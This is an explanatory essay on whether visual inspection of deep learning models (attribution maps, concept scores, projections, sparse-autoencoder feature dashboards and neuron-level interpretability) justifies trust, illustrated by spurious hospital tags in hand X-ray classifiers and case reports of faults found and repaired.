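# Visual inspection, diagnosis and refinement of deep learning models as grounds for trust

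## Trust in a model and the three tasks of visual analysis

Deep learning models learn their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer from the millions of numbers inside them. Researchers have therefore built tools that visualise models through heatmaps over an input image, scatterplots of internal activity and interactive displays of where the errors occur. People use these tools to understand a model, find its faults and repair them. Many makers of such tools also claim that looking inside a model gives a person grounds to trust it. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) surveyed the field in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* and found that the most common purpose was to understand how models decide, "so we can place trust in a model".

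### A network that reads the tag

Radiologists routinely judge a child's stage of growth from an X-ray of the hand. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do the same with 12,282 radiographs from a 2017 competition, using five classes from infancy to post-puberty. For some networks, they first deliberately added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the images of pre-pubertal children, so that they would know in advance what was wrong with those networks. These networks learned to predict "pre-puberty" when the tag was present.

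A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. It takes in pixel values, combines them at each layer using adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs five scores, one per age class. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right labels, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure distinguishes bone from ink. If a tag in the corner predicts the label as well as the finger joints do, and is easier to pick up, the weights will probably end up depending on the tag.

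Developers then check the network by its test accuracy, the share of right answers on images kept out of training. These test images are meant to represent the images the network will be used on later, but they usually come from the same collection as the training images. If images of young hands carry the tag in the training set, they also carry it in the test set, and a network that relies on the tag can answer correctly on both. A radiologist who sees only the test accuracy therefore cannot tell whether the network is using the tag or the bones.

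The tag is a spurious signal: something in the data that predicts the label but has no real connection with the task. Adebayo and colleagues point out that it takes domain expertise to settle which signals are spurious, since the statistics look the same either way. They also measure how far a network depends on one. Take images without the tag that the network puts in some other class, paste the tag on, and count how often the answer flips to the tagged class *j*:

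spurious score = P( answer with tag = *j*, given that the answer without tag ≠ *j* )

They call a network spurious if it goes above 0.85, and normal if it stays below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tried. The check is easy to run, but only someone who already suspects the tag has a reason to run it.

Such signals also occur in hospital data without experimenters adding them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from one system and 1.2 percent of those from the other. They measured the network's performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on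 new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from a third. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the first test, and a separate network correctly identified the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time.

The third system had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is a rough figure, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between hospitals may contribute. In a more convincing follow-up, they built training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. A tenfold imbalance raised the score on test images from those two hospitals but did not produce a similar gain at the outside hospital.

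Testing a model on outside data helps, but it can still miss weaknesses. The network that won the 2017 hand X-ray competition agreed almost perfectly with radiologists (a concordance of 0.991) and also performed well on images from elsewhere, according to AuntMinnie's trade report *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*. Yet *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports that many simple changes to the images, such as flips and shifts in brightness, led to significantly larger errors. The changes tested included adding the ordinary marker that shows which side of the body is in view. This does not prove that the network relied on markers, but it does mean that the network had a weakness under ordinary clinical conditions that two good scores had not revealed.

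The problem has persisted into the 2020s. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a Spanish set of chest X-rays to recognise five conditions, then blanked out parts of the test images. For all five, the networks did better on images with the lungs removed than on images of the lungs alone. Part of this may have a legitimate explanation, since some signs, such as an enlarged heart, are visible outside the lungs. Such an explanation is harder to find for pneumonia, which affects the lungs themselves.

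### Understanding, diagnosis and refinement

If a model can score well despite a fault like this, it is reasonable to try looking inside it. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) divides visual analysis into three tasks, and later surveys have kept this division.

They define understanding as finding out why models behave as they do and why they differ from one another. One family of tools draws each image as a dot and puts dots close together when their images cause similar activity inside the network. Another draws the network itself, with thicker lines for more important connections. In an early example of the second kind, a network sorted points in a head scan into brain and not-brain, and the lines showed that it had classified one point as not-brain mainly because of its position. Judging whether position is a good reason takes knowledge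 of anatomy. With the hand X-rays, a developer might notice that tagged hands form a tight cluster, separate from untagged hands of the same age. Or she might look at an attribution map, a picture that colours each part of the input by its computed importance for the output, and find the colour concentrated on the letters MGH.

The 2017 definition of diagnosis fits this case badly. Liu and colleagues have in mind a training process that fails to converge or converges on poor performance, and their example tools start from visible errors. Squares, for instance, draws each image as a small box, solid if the model classified it correctly and striped if it didn't, so errors stand out. But the X-ray network converges, and its boxes are nearly all solid. Diagnosis therefore has to be defined more broadly, as using displays to find a fault in a model and its cause, whether or not any score looks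 bad. For the X-ray network, this means getting from "there is colour on the tag" to "the network answers pre-puberty because of the tag". The second statement is a causal claim that the picture only suggests, and pasting the tag onto X-rays of other hands tests it.

Refinement means changing the data, the training, the architecture or the weights in response to what inspection showed. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which the user picks or relabels training images on screen and the model updates. In one, a user chose 43 images by eye from a tree-shaped display, and the classifier trained on them reached 97.43 percent accuracy. For the hand X-rays, the developer could blank out the tags and retrain the model, or spread the tags evenly over the five classes so that the tags no longer predict the class.

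Blanking the tag may leave other traces of the hospital in the image, and the chest X-ray results suggest that networks are very good at finding them. A successful repair can also lower the score on the old test set, because the network can no longer use the shortcut there. Liu and colleagues define refinement as improving "performance and robustness", as if the two went together, but removing a spurious signal can improve robustness while lowering measured performance. A developer who watches only the old test score may therefore discard the better network.

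### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

If the developer has done all this, should the radiologist trust the network? The usual definition of trust comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine. Trust in this sense is a state of a person, so it can be high or low whatever the machine is like.

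Trustworthiness is a property of the model, namely how reliable it actually is for the task at hand. This depends on where the model is used. The network that relies on the tag may do well for years in a hospital where the tag really does go with young patients, but do badly anywhere else.

Lee and See plot a person's trust in a system against the system's capability. Trust is calibrated when it stays near the diagonal, where it matches capability, so it is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. Overtrust falls above the diagonal, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls below it, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

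Calibration on average is not enough, and Lee and See add resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A radiologist who rates their trust in the tagged network and in a sound one at four out of five has poor resolution, even if four is about right as an average for the two. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions and occasions, such as using this network on untagged images from this scanner, or to the system as a whole.

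Reliance is what people do with a model's output. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A radiologist may doubt the network and still accept its answer at the end of a long shift, or trust it but not use it because opening the software takes longer than reading the film. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted outputs therefore measure different things.

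The same review describes three bases of trust in a system: its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it to do). Test accuracy gives information about a model's performance, and visual inspection of its internals gives information about its process. For the tagged network the two conflict, which is when process information is worth having. But Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms "seem capable" of achieving their goals, so an algorithm can gain trust by seeming capable even if it is not.

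### One word for two things

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) reviewed 200 papers from twelve years in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, the largest survey of visualization for this purpose. They adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but say they will use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

The goal of "enhancing trust" leaves out tools that work by lowering it. If a heatmap highlights the hospital tag, the radiologist's trust in the model should fall. That counts as a failure if the goal is to enhance trust, even though her trust is now better calibrated. Worse, an attractive display that makes people comfortable with a bad model counts as enhancing trust, and using the same word for enhancing and calibrating trust leaves no way to describe the problem. *Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty*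 (Boley and Sun, 2022), drawing on earlier work in visual analytics, notes that an analyst's trust tends to be high both when there is little uncertainty and the analyst knows it, and when there is uncertainty but the analyst is unaware of it. A study that measures only trust cannot distinguish these two situations.

The survey is still useful for seeing where things can go wrong. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues used the literature and a small questionnaire among practitioners to distinguish five levels at which trust can be at issue, in the order in which people build a model. The right-hand column applies these levels to the hand X-rays.

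| Level | What is at issue | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data | Reliability of the source, openness about how people collected the data | Which hospitals sent the images, and do their tags go with age? |
| 2. Processed data | Labels, outliers, bias against subgroups, choice of features | Did anyone crop the tags out? Are the age labels right? |
| 3. Learning method | Familiarity, interpretability, fairness of the algorithm | Does this kind of network tend to pick up small, sharp marks? |
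| 4. Concrete model | Performance, comparison of versions, "what if" questions | What does this trained network answer if the tag moves to another hand? |
| 5. Evaluation and user expectations | Validation of scores, agreement among colleagues, the user's own biases | Does the test set share the tag? Does the radiologist see what she hopes to see? |

The survey places understanding, diagnosis and refinement at level 3, the learning method, along with a fourth task, comparing algorithms. This placement fits a spurious signal poorly, because the tag enters at level 1, causes harm at level 4 and goes unnoticed at level 5. Someone who studies only the learning method can work carefully and still miss it. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues warn that problems at early stages accumulate in later ones. They also observe that makers of visual tools most often validate a model by its scores, which they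 consider insufficient on its own.

### The chain from picture to trust

The claim that visual inspection justifies trust combines five claims. The picture must be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network computes. The viewer must read it correctly, and that reading must lead to the fault, if there is one. The repair must work. Finally, the person's trust must rise if the network is now sound and fall if it is not. Failure at any step undermines the result. For example, a faithful heatmap does not help a radiologist who mistakes the colour on the tag for noise.

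Different links need different kinds of evidence. Faithfulness can be checked partly by mathematics, because a heatmap is the output of a formula and one can sometimes prove what the formula can and cannot reflect. Controlled experiments can test whether viewers read the picture correctly, by having people predict what a model will do, some with the picture and some without. Case reports show that people have found and repaired faults, but not how often they succeed, since nobody writes up a fault they overlooked. Experiments with planted faults can measure that rate. Testing a repair requires comparing the model before and after it, on images where the spurious signal is absent or misleading. For the last link, the best evidence comes from experiments that give people both good and bad models, and from clinical studies in which doctors read images with the model's help, provided that they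 count accepted errors separately from accepted right answers. Observing developers at work shows whether anyone goes through these steps outside a study.

The chain also has to cover inspections that find nothing, which are probably the most common kind and the most likely to end in trust. The value of a clean result depends on how often the method catches real faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one network in five relies on a spurious signal, and that inspection catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. A clean inspection then lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 11. If inspection catches only one in ten, the risk is still about 18 percent, and a radiologist who feels much safer after seeing the pictures is less well calibrated than before.

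## How the visual explanations are made

A developer can use several kinds of picture to check whether the hand X-ray network relies on the hospital tag. The pictures display different quantities, and some could show the tag's effect without showing the tag itself.

### Attribution maps

Write S(x) for the score that a network gives one chosen class on image x. If the network were linear, this score would be a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights would show how much each pixel counts. Deep networks aren't linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the slopes of that function, known as the gradient, as a map:

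M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

One backward pass through the network (back-propagation, which training programs already include) gives the slopes for all pixels at once. A colour pixel has three slopes, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value. The resulting picture is grainy, and brightest where a tiny change to a pixel would change the score most.

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but the developer often needs to know the effect of a big one, such as removing the tag, and the two can differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance,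 even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. Similarly, a network's score for "pre-puberty" could already be so high that a slightly fainter tag wouldn't change it, and the gradient map would then be dark at the tag even though the tag is causing the error.

The slopes are also unstable. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for every noisy copy, and averages the maps:

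M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here N(0, σ²) is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye, since they had no correct map to compare with. The smoothed map looks cleaner, but they acknowledge that the graininess of the original might have been accurate. If the network does use scattered pixels, the smoothed map won't show it.

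When researchers know which part of an image matters, they can measure how well a map highlights it instead of judging by eye. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-drawn scenes of coloured objects, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A good map should put most of its brightness on that sphere, and the fraction that falls there is called mass accuracy. SmoothGrad did best with 5 percent noise and 300 copies. With the settings that Smilkov and colleagues suggested, its mass accuracy was at least 0.10 lower and not much better than the plain gradient's. Developers working with real X-rays can't tune the settings this way because they don't have outlines of the regions that matter.

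Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with flat spots by measuring slopes along a whole path. It needs a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. The program fades the real image in from the baseline, averages the slopes it meets on the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance that pixel has moved:

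IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent. The user can check the result, because the attributions of all pixels must add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 2), with baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, 2α). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 2α on the path and averages 1. Since x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is 1 × 1 = 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals α and averages ½. Since x₂ changes by 2, its attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. The attributions sum to 2, which equals f(1, 2) − f(0, 0). Multiplying the plain gradient at (1, 2) by the inputs would give 2 for each variable, for a total of 4, twice the change in f.

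But the function x₁ + x₂/2 also gets attributions of 1 and 1 at this point. Setting x₁ to zero halves this sum, whereas it reduces the product to zero. Integrated Gradients divides credit among the inputs without showing how they combine, a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. If the tag affected the network only on images of small hands, the map would colour the tag and hand much as it would if each influenced the network separately.

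The baseline also affects the picture. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Growth plates in a child's hand show up as dark gaps between the bones, so a black baseline could leave them almost uncoloured even if the network relies on them. On the computer-drawn scenes, which have grey backgrounds, Integrated Gradients did well with a baseline of average colour but reached a mass accuracy of only 0.27 with a black one.

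LIME works without access to the network's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into patches of similar pixels and make many copies with random patches greyed out. They run the network on every copy, then fit a simple linear model that predicts the network's score from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This linear model is a local surrogate, meaning that it approximates the network only near that image. In their example, the viewer sees the ten most important patches, with the rest of the image greyed out.

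The surrogate can explain a prediction only in terms of image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain. If a patch contains both the tag and part of the wrist, LIME cannot separate their effects. A linear surrogate also fits badly where the network is strongly non-linear even close to the image, though the user can measure the fit and should probably check it before looking at the visual explanation.

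Another group of methods alters the rules of back-propagation. Ordinarily, the gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvnet ignores that condition and passes any positive signal, while guided back-propagation requires both an active unit and a positive signal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that discarding negative signals can hide inputs that count against the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and divides it, layer by layer, among the units below in proportion to what each contributed. Grad-CAM goes back only to the last convolutional layer, where units still correspond to regions of the image. It weights each channel of that layer by its average gradient, adds the channels up, drops negative values and stretches the result over the image. The result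 is a blurry patch that may be too coarse to distinguish the letters MGH from the bones beside them.

LRP and guided back-propagation did very well on the computer-drawn scenes, and Grad-CAM and Deconvnet did worst. However, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods that alter back-propagation and found that all except DeepLIFT produce maps that don't depend on the weights in the network's later layers. The paper partly proves why mathematically. On one photograph, the LRP map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the map for "King Charles spaniel", and the LRP rule used was essentially the one that did best on the computer-drawn scenes. A map can therefore highlight the right object but show very little about why the network preferred one answer to another. On a hand X-ray, it might highlight the tag just as strongly for "post-puberty" as for "pre-puberty".

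Turning the numbers into colours involves further choices. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far higher values than the rest, so a map can come out almost entirely black unless the program caps those values. Some methods multiply the map by the image, which makes the map look sharper, but the sharpness may come from the image itself. If black has the value zero, multiplying also means that a black ball on a white background is never highlighted.

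In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace much of the disagreement between maps to choices that users rarely see: how to define a feature's absence, which baseline and path to use, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A developer who tries several methods and keeps the clearest picture is also choosing a set of assumptions, perhaps without realising it.

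### Feature visualization

An attribution map belongs to one image. Feature visualization instead produces a new image that excites some part of the network as much as possible. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes by looking for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term penalises large pixel values, and λ sets how heavily. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The program starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises the score. To study a single unit inside the network, one replaces S with that unit's activation. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the probability, because a program can also raise a class's probability by making the other classes less likely, and maximising the probability produced less clear images.

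The images look like collages of different aspects of an object. For the tagged network, an image for "pre-puberty" might contain fragments of letters. Or it might contain only small bones, if those raise the score enough, because the search stops at a local optimum and other optima may look different. The image also doesn't show how the unit behaves on ordinary inputs, where its activation is lower, or how often it is active.

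### Concept scores

People reason about stripes or growth plates, which no single pixel represents. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how an output depends on a concept that the user supplies through examples. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
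2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra image, compute the slope of the zebra score along v. A positive slope means that slightly more "stripe" in this layer would raise the score.
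5. Report the share of zebra images with a positive slope.
6. Repeat with other random pictures, and discard the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

With a(x) for the layer's activity on image x, and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score, steps 4 and 5 are

TCAV score = share of class images x for which ∇h(a(x)) · v > 0

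The user sees a bar chart with one bar per concept. Because the score counts only the sign of each effect, a concept that raises the zebra score slightly on every image gets 1.0, while one that raises it a lot on 60 percent of images gets 0.6. The vector v may also represent something besides the named concept, such as fabric if most of the striped pictures show fabric. Like the spurious score, TCAV can only test what somebody already suspects.

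### Ranking training examples

Influence functions connect a prediction with the training data. They estimate how the loss L on a test image, meaning the size of the network's error there, would change if one training image z counted slightly more during training:

influence of z on the test image = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), describes how the error on z changes with the weights, which determines the direction in which z moves them. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse converts that movement into the shift in weights that would result once the opposing effect of the other training images is included. Multiplying by ∇L(test) gives the effect of this shift on the error for the test image. If the result is negative, z helped the network get the test image right.

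The developer sees the test X-ray next to the training images that most helped or harmed the prediction. For a tagged hand, the helpful images would probably be tagged hands of young children. The formula doesn't identify what these images have in common, so she has to notice the tag herself and not attribute the similarity to small bones.

The calculation is also approximate, for two reasons. A network with 25 million weights has an H with 625 trillion entries, which programs can only estimate. The derivation also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is often untrue of deep networks, and that the change in the data is small, which is untrue when a thousand tagged images are removed at once.

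### Projections

The scatterplots that show each image as a dot are projections. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and a projection turns each list into a dot on a flat screen. It cannot preserve all the distances between images. For example, at most three points on a flat surface can be equally far from one another, but a layer with 1,000 numbers per image has room for 1,001 such points. The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to preserve neighbourhoods rather than large distances.

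t-SNE begins by converting distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summing over all k other than i

The program chooses each σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a number called the perplexity, which the user sets. It combines p(j|i) and p(i|j) into one value pᵢⱼ for each pair. For the dots on the screen it computes similar values qᵢⱼ, but with the curve 1/(1 + distance²), which falls off more slowly and so leaves more room between groups. Then it moves the dots step by step to reduce

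Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This sum grows much more if close neighbours end up far apart than if distant points end up close. UMAP works from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. It pulls linked dots together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

Both methods can show clusters that do not exist in the data. With a low perplexity, each point is tied to only a few others. Even in random data, some small groups of points are closer together by chance, and the program draws each as a separate clump. t-SNE also spreads out tight groups and compresses loose ones because σᵢ adapts to the local density, so neither the sizes of clusters nor the gaps between them mean much.

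If the tagged hands form a separate cluster, the developer can rerun the projection with other settings and random starts, and check whether tagged hands are also each other's nearest neighbours in the original numbers. If they are, the network detects the tag, though its answers may not depend on it.

### Feature dashboards for language models

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers x for every token. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, which makes it hard to understand the model neuron by neuron. In the standard example, from an image network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

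Combinations of neurons can be clearer than single ones. Imagine that neuron A is active for cats and cars, and neuron B for cars and boats. Then A without B means cat, both together mean car, and B without A means boat, so two neurons carry three features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such features automatically. It computes the activation of each feature as

aᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

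where eᵢ is a direction it has learned to look for and cᵢ an offset. It then rebuilds the original activity from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, which rewards accurate rebuilding and charges a price for every active feature. The autoencoder may have many thousands of features to choose from, but only a few are active on any token. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, applies the same encoder formula in transcoders, a close relative, and reports about 10 to 20 active features per token in the part of the small model GPT-2 that decides which earlier words to attend to.

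A feature dashboard is a page about one such feature. It typically shows a short label, the words that the feature makes the model more likely to write, and the passages that activate the feature most, with the active tokens coloured in. Another language model often writes the label. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, for example, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the open model Llama-3-8B and automatically generated labels for its features.

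The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it look tidier than it is, because weaker activations are far more common and may have little to do with the label. The features people share are also the ones with striking labels. Anthropic's public catalogue for one of its models offers 1,000 randomly selected features from each training run, and a commenter on the LessWrong post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* recommends these for judging how readable the average feature is. The rebuilt activity x̂ never matches x perfectly, so the dashboards miss some of what the model computes. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also produce some neat-looking features, so a readable dashboard alone doesn't show that the model learned the concept.

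Steering tests a label more strictly. While the model is running, the researcher adds a multiple of dᵢ to its activity, or holds aᵢ at a chosen value, and reads the output. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* describes Anthropic's public demonstration of this, which set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level. If the model brings up the bridge in unrelated conversations, the label passes the test. If it starts writing about San Francisco in general, the label is too narrow. Switching a feature off instead tests whether a particular answer depends on it.

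Steering mainly tests whether a label describes the feature's effect on the output, while the coloured passages test whether it describes the inputs that activate the feature. A label can pass one test and fail the other. Steering may also raise the feature far above its normal levels, so the result shows what the feature can do but not necessarily what it usually does.

### Are single neurons already readable?

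A sparse autoencoder is a trained approximation, so a dashboard that describes it correctly can still be wrong about the model. Reading the model's neurons directly would avoid this problem. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. The view that neurons are too tangled to read directly was still standard that August, when *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) stated it as a starting point.

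In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence, including a well-known example that Cammarata had helped to find. When each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent had one main job, about 7 percent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, newer models and a pattern in how neurons develop. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself". These responses look like an arbitrary mixture in the finished neuron, but watching it grow shows that it has one job with an offshoot. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent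 figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) used tests that depend less on such judgements. They studied a model that sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron studied, which a separate model used to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description separates relevant passages from random ones. In a harder test with a more impressive result, they removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated token by token from its description. This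 repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve. They still found some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. With the same 2.9 percent limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Most neurons could still have one job, as claimed, but a person who understands every neuron may be unable to explain a single prediction because it depends on so many of them.

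In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatically written description of when the neuron fires doesn't include the name. A dashboard that shows only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly would make it look incoherent.

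Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept in one context and a different one in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of these have some connection with the fact. To see what a neuron adds, they used a readout called the J-lens, which uses gradients averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, so J-lens readings can be wrong.

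The dispute may arise partly because researchers are looking at different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack many features into few dimensions in the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information, but not in the neurons. If so, autoencoders could remain useful for the residual stream even if they aren't needed for neurons. On the present evidence, the old claim that most neurons are unreadable looks too strong, at least for recent models and strong activations.

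In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), readable neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

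## Case reports of faults found and repaired with visual tools

Makers of visual tools mostly support them with case reports, in which someone looks at a display, notices something odd, works out the cause and changes the model. The better reports also measure whether the change helped. The cases from before 2020 concern models that nobody would build today, but they show most clearly how someone gets from a picture to a repair and where the reasoning can go wrong.

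### Filters in an early image network

In 2012 a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues had an error rate of 16.4 percent on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 26.1 percent for the runner-up. Nobody really knew why the design worked, so improving it meant trial and error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tried visualizing the network's internal workings instead.

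The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a square of weights that responds to a simple pattern, such as an edge, and one can draw it directly as a tiny picture. For the second layer, Zeiler and Fergus used their Deconvnet method to trace strong activations back to the pixels that caused them. They saw two problems. The first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and the second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image at points too far apart.

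They blamed the aliasing on the stride, the distance the filters moved at each step, which was four pixels. They reduced the stride to two pixels and the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The new pictures showed no aliasing and fewer filters that did nothing. On the validation images, the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) fell from 18.1 to 16.5 percent.

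The 18.1 percent comes from Zeiler and Fergus's own rebuilt copy of the 2012 network, which matched the published result to within 0.1 points, so the baseline is fair. But their new network also had denser connections in three later layers, which may account for some of the gain. They then enlarged the same three layers, without citing any picture as the reason, and the error fell by another half a point, so ordinary trial and error was evidently still helping too.

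The fault in this case was an inefficient design. The pictures suggested what to try, but the reason to trust the new network more was its usual test score, which was enough to confirm the repair.

The photographs that most activated one fifth-layer unit in Zeiler and Fergus's network seemed to have nothing in common, but the projection showed that the unit responded to the grass behind the objects. This might be harmless or a spurious signal, depending on which answers rely on it. To find out what the network's answers depend on, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test images and recorded the output. When the square covered a dog's face but left its ball visible, the answer changed from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball". Their three examples of this kind suggest that the network mostly uses the objects themselves.

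### A classifier that recognised horses by a caption

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces. Researchers now use the name for models that get the right answer from the wrong cue. The best-known example, which also involves horses, comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

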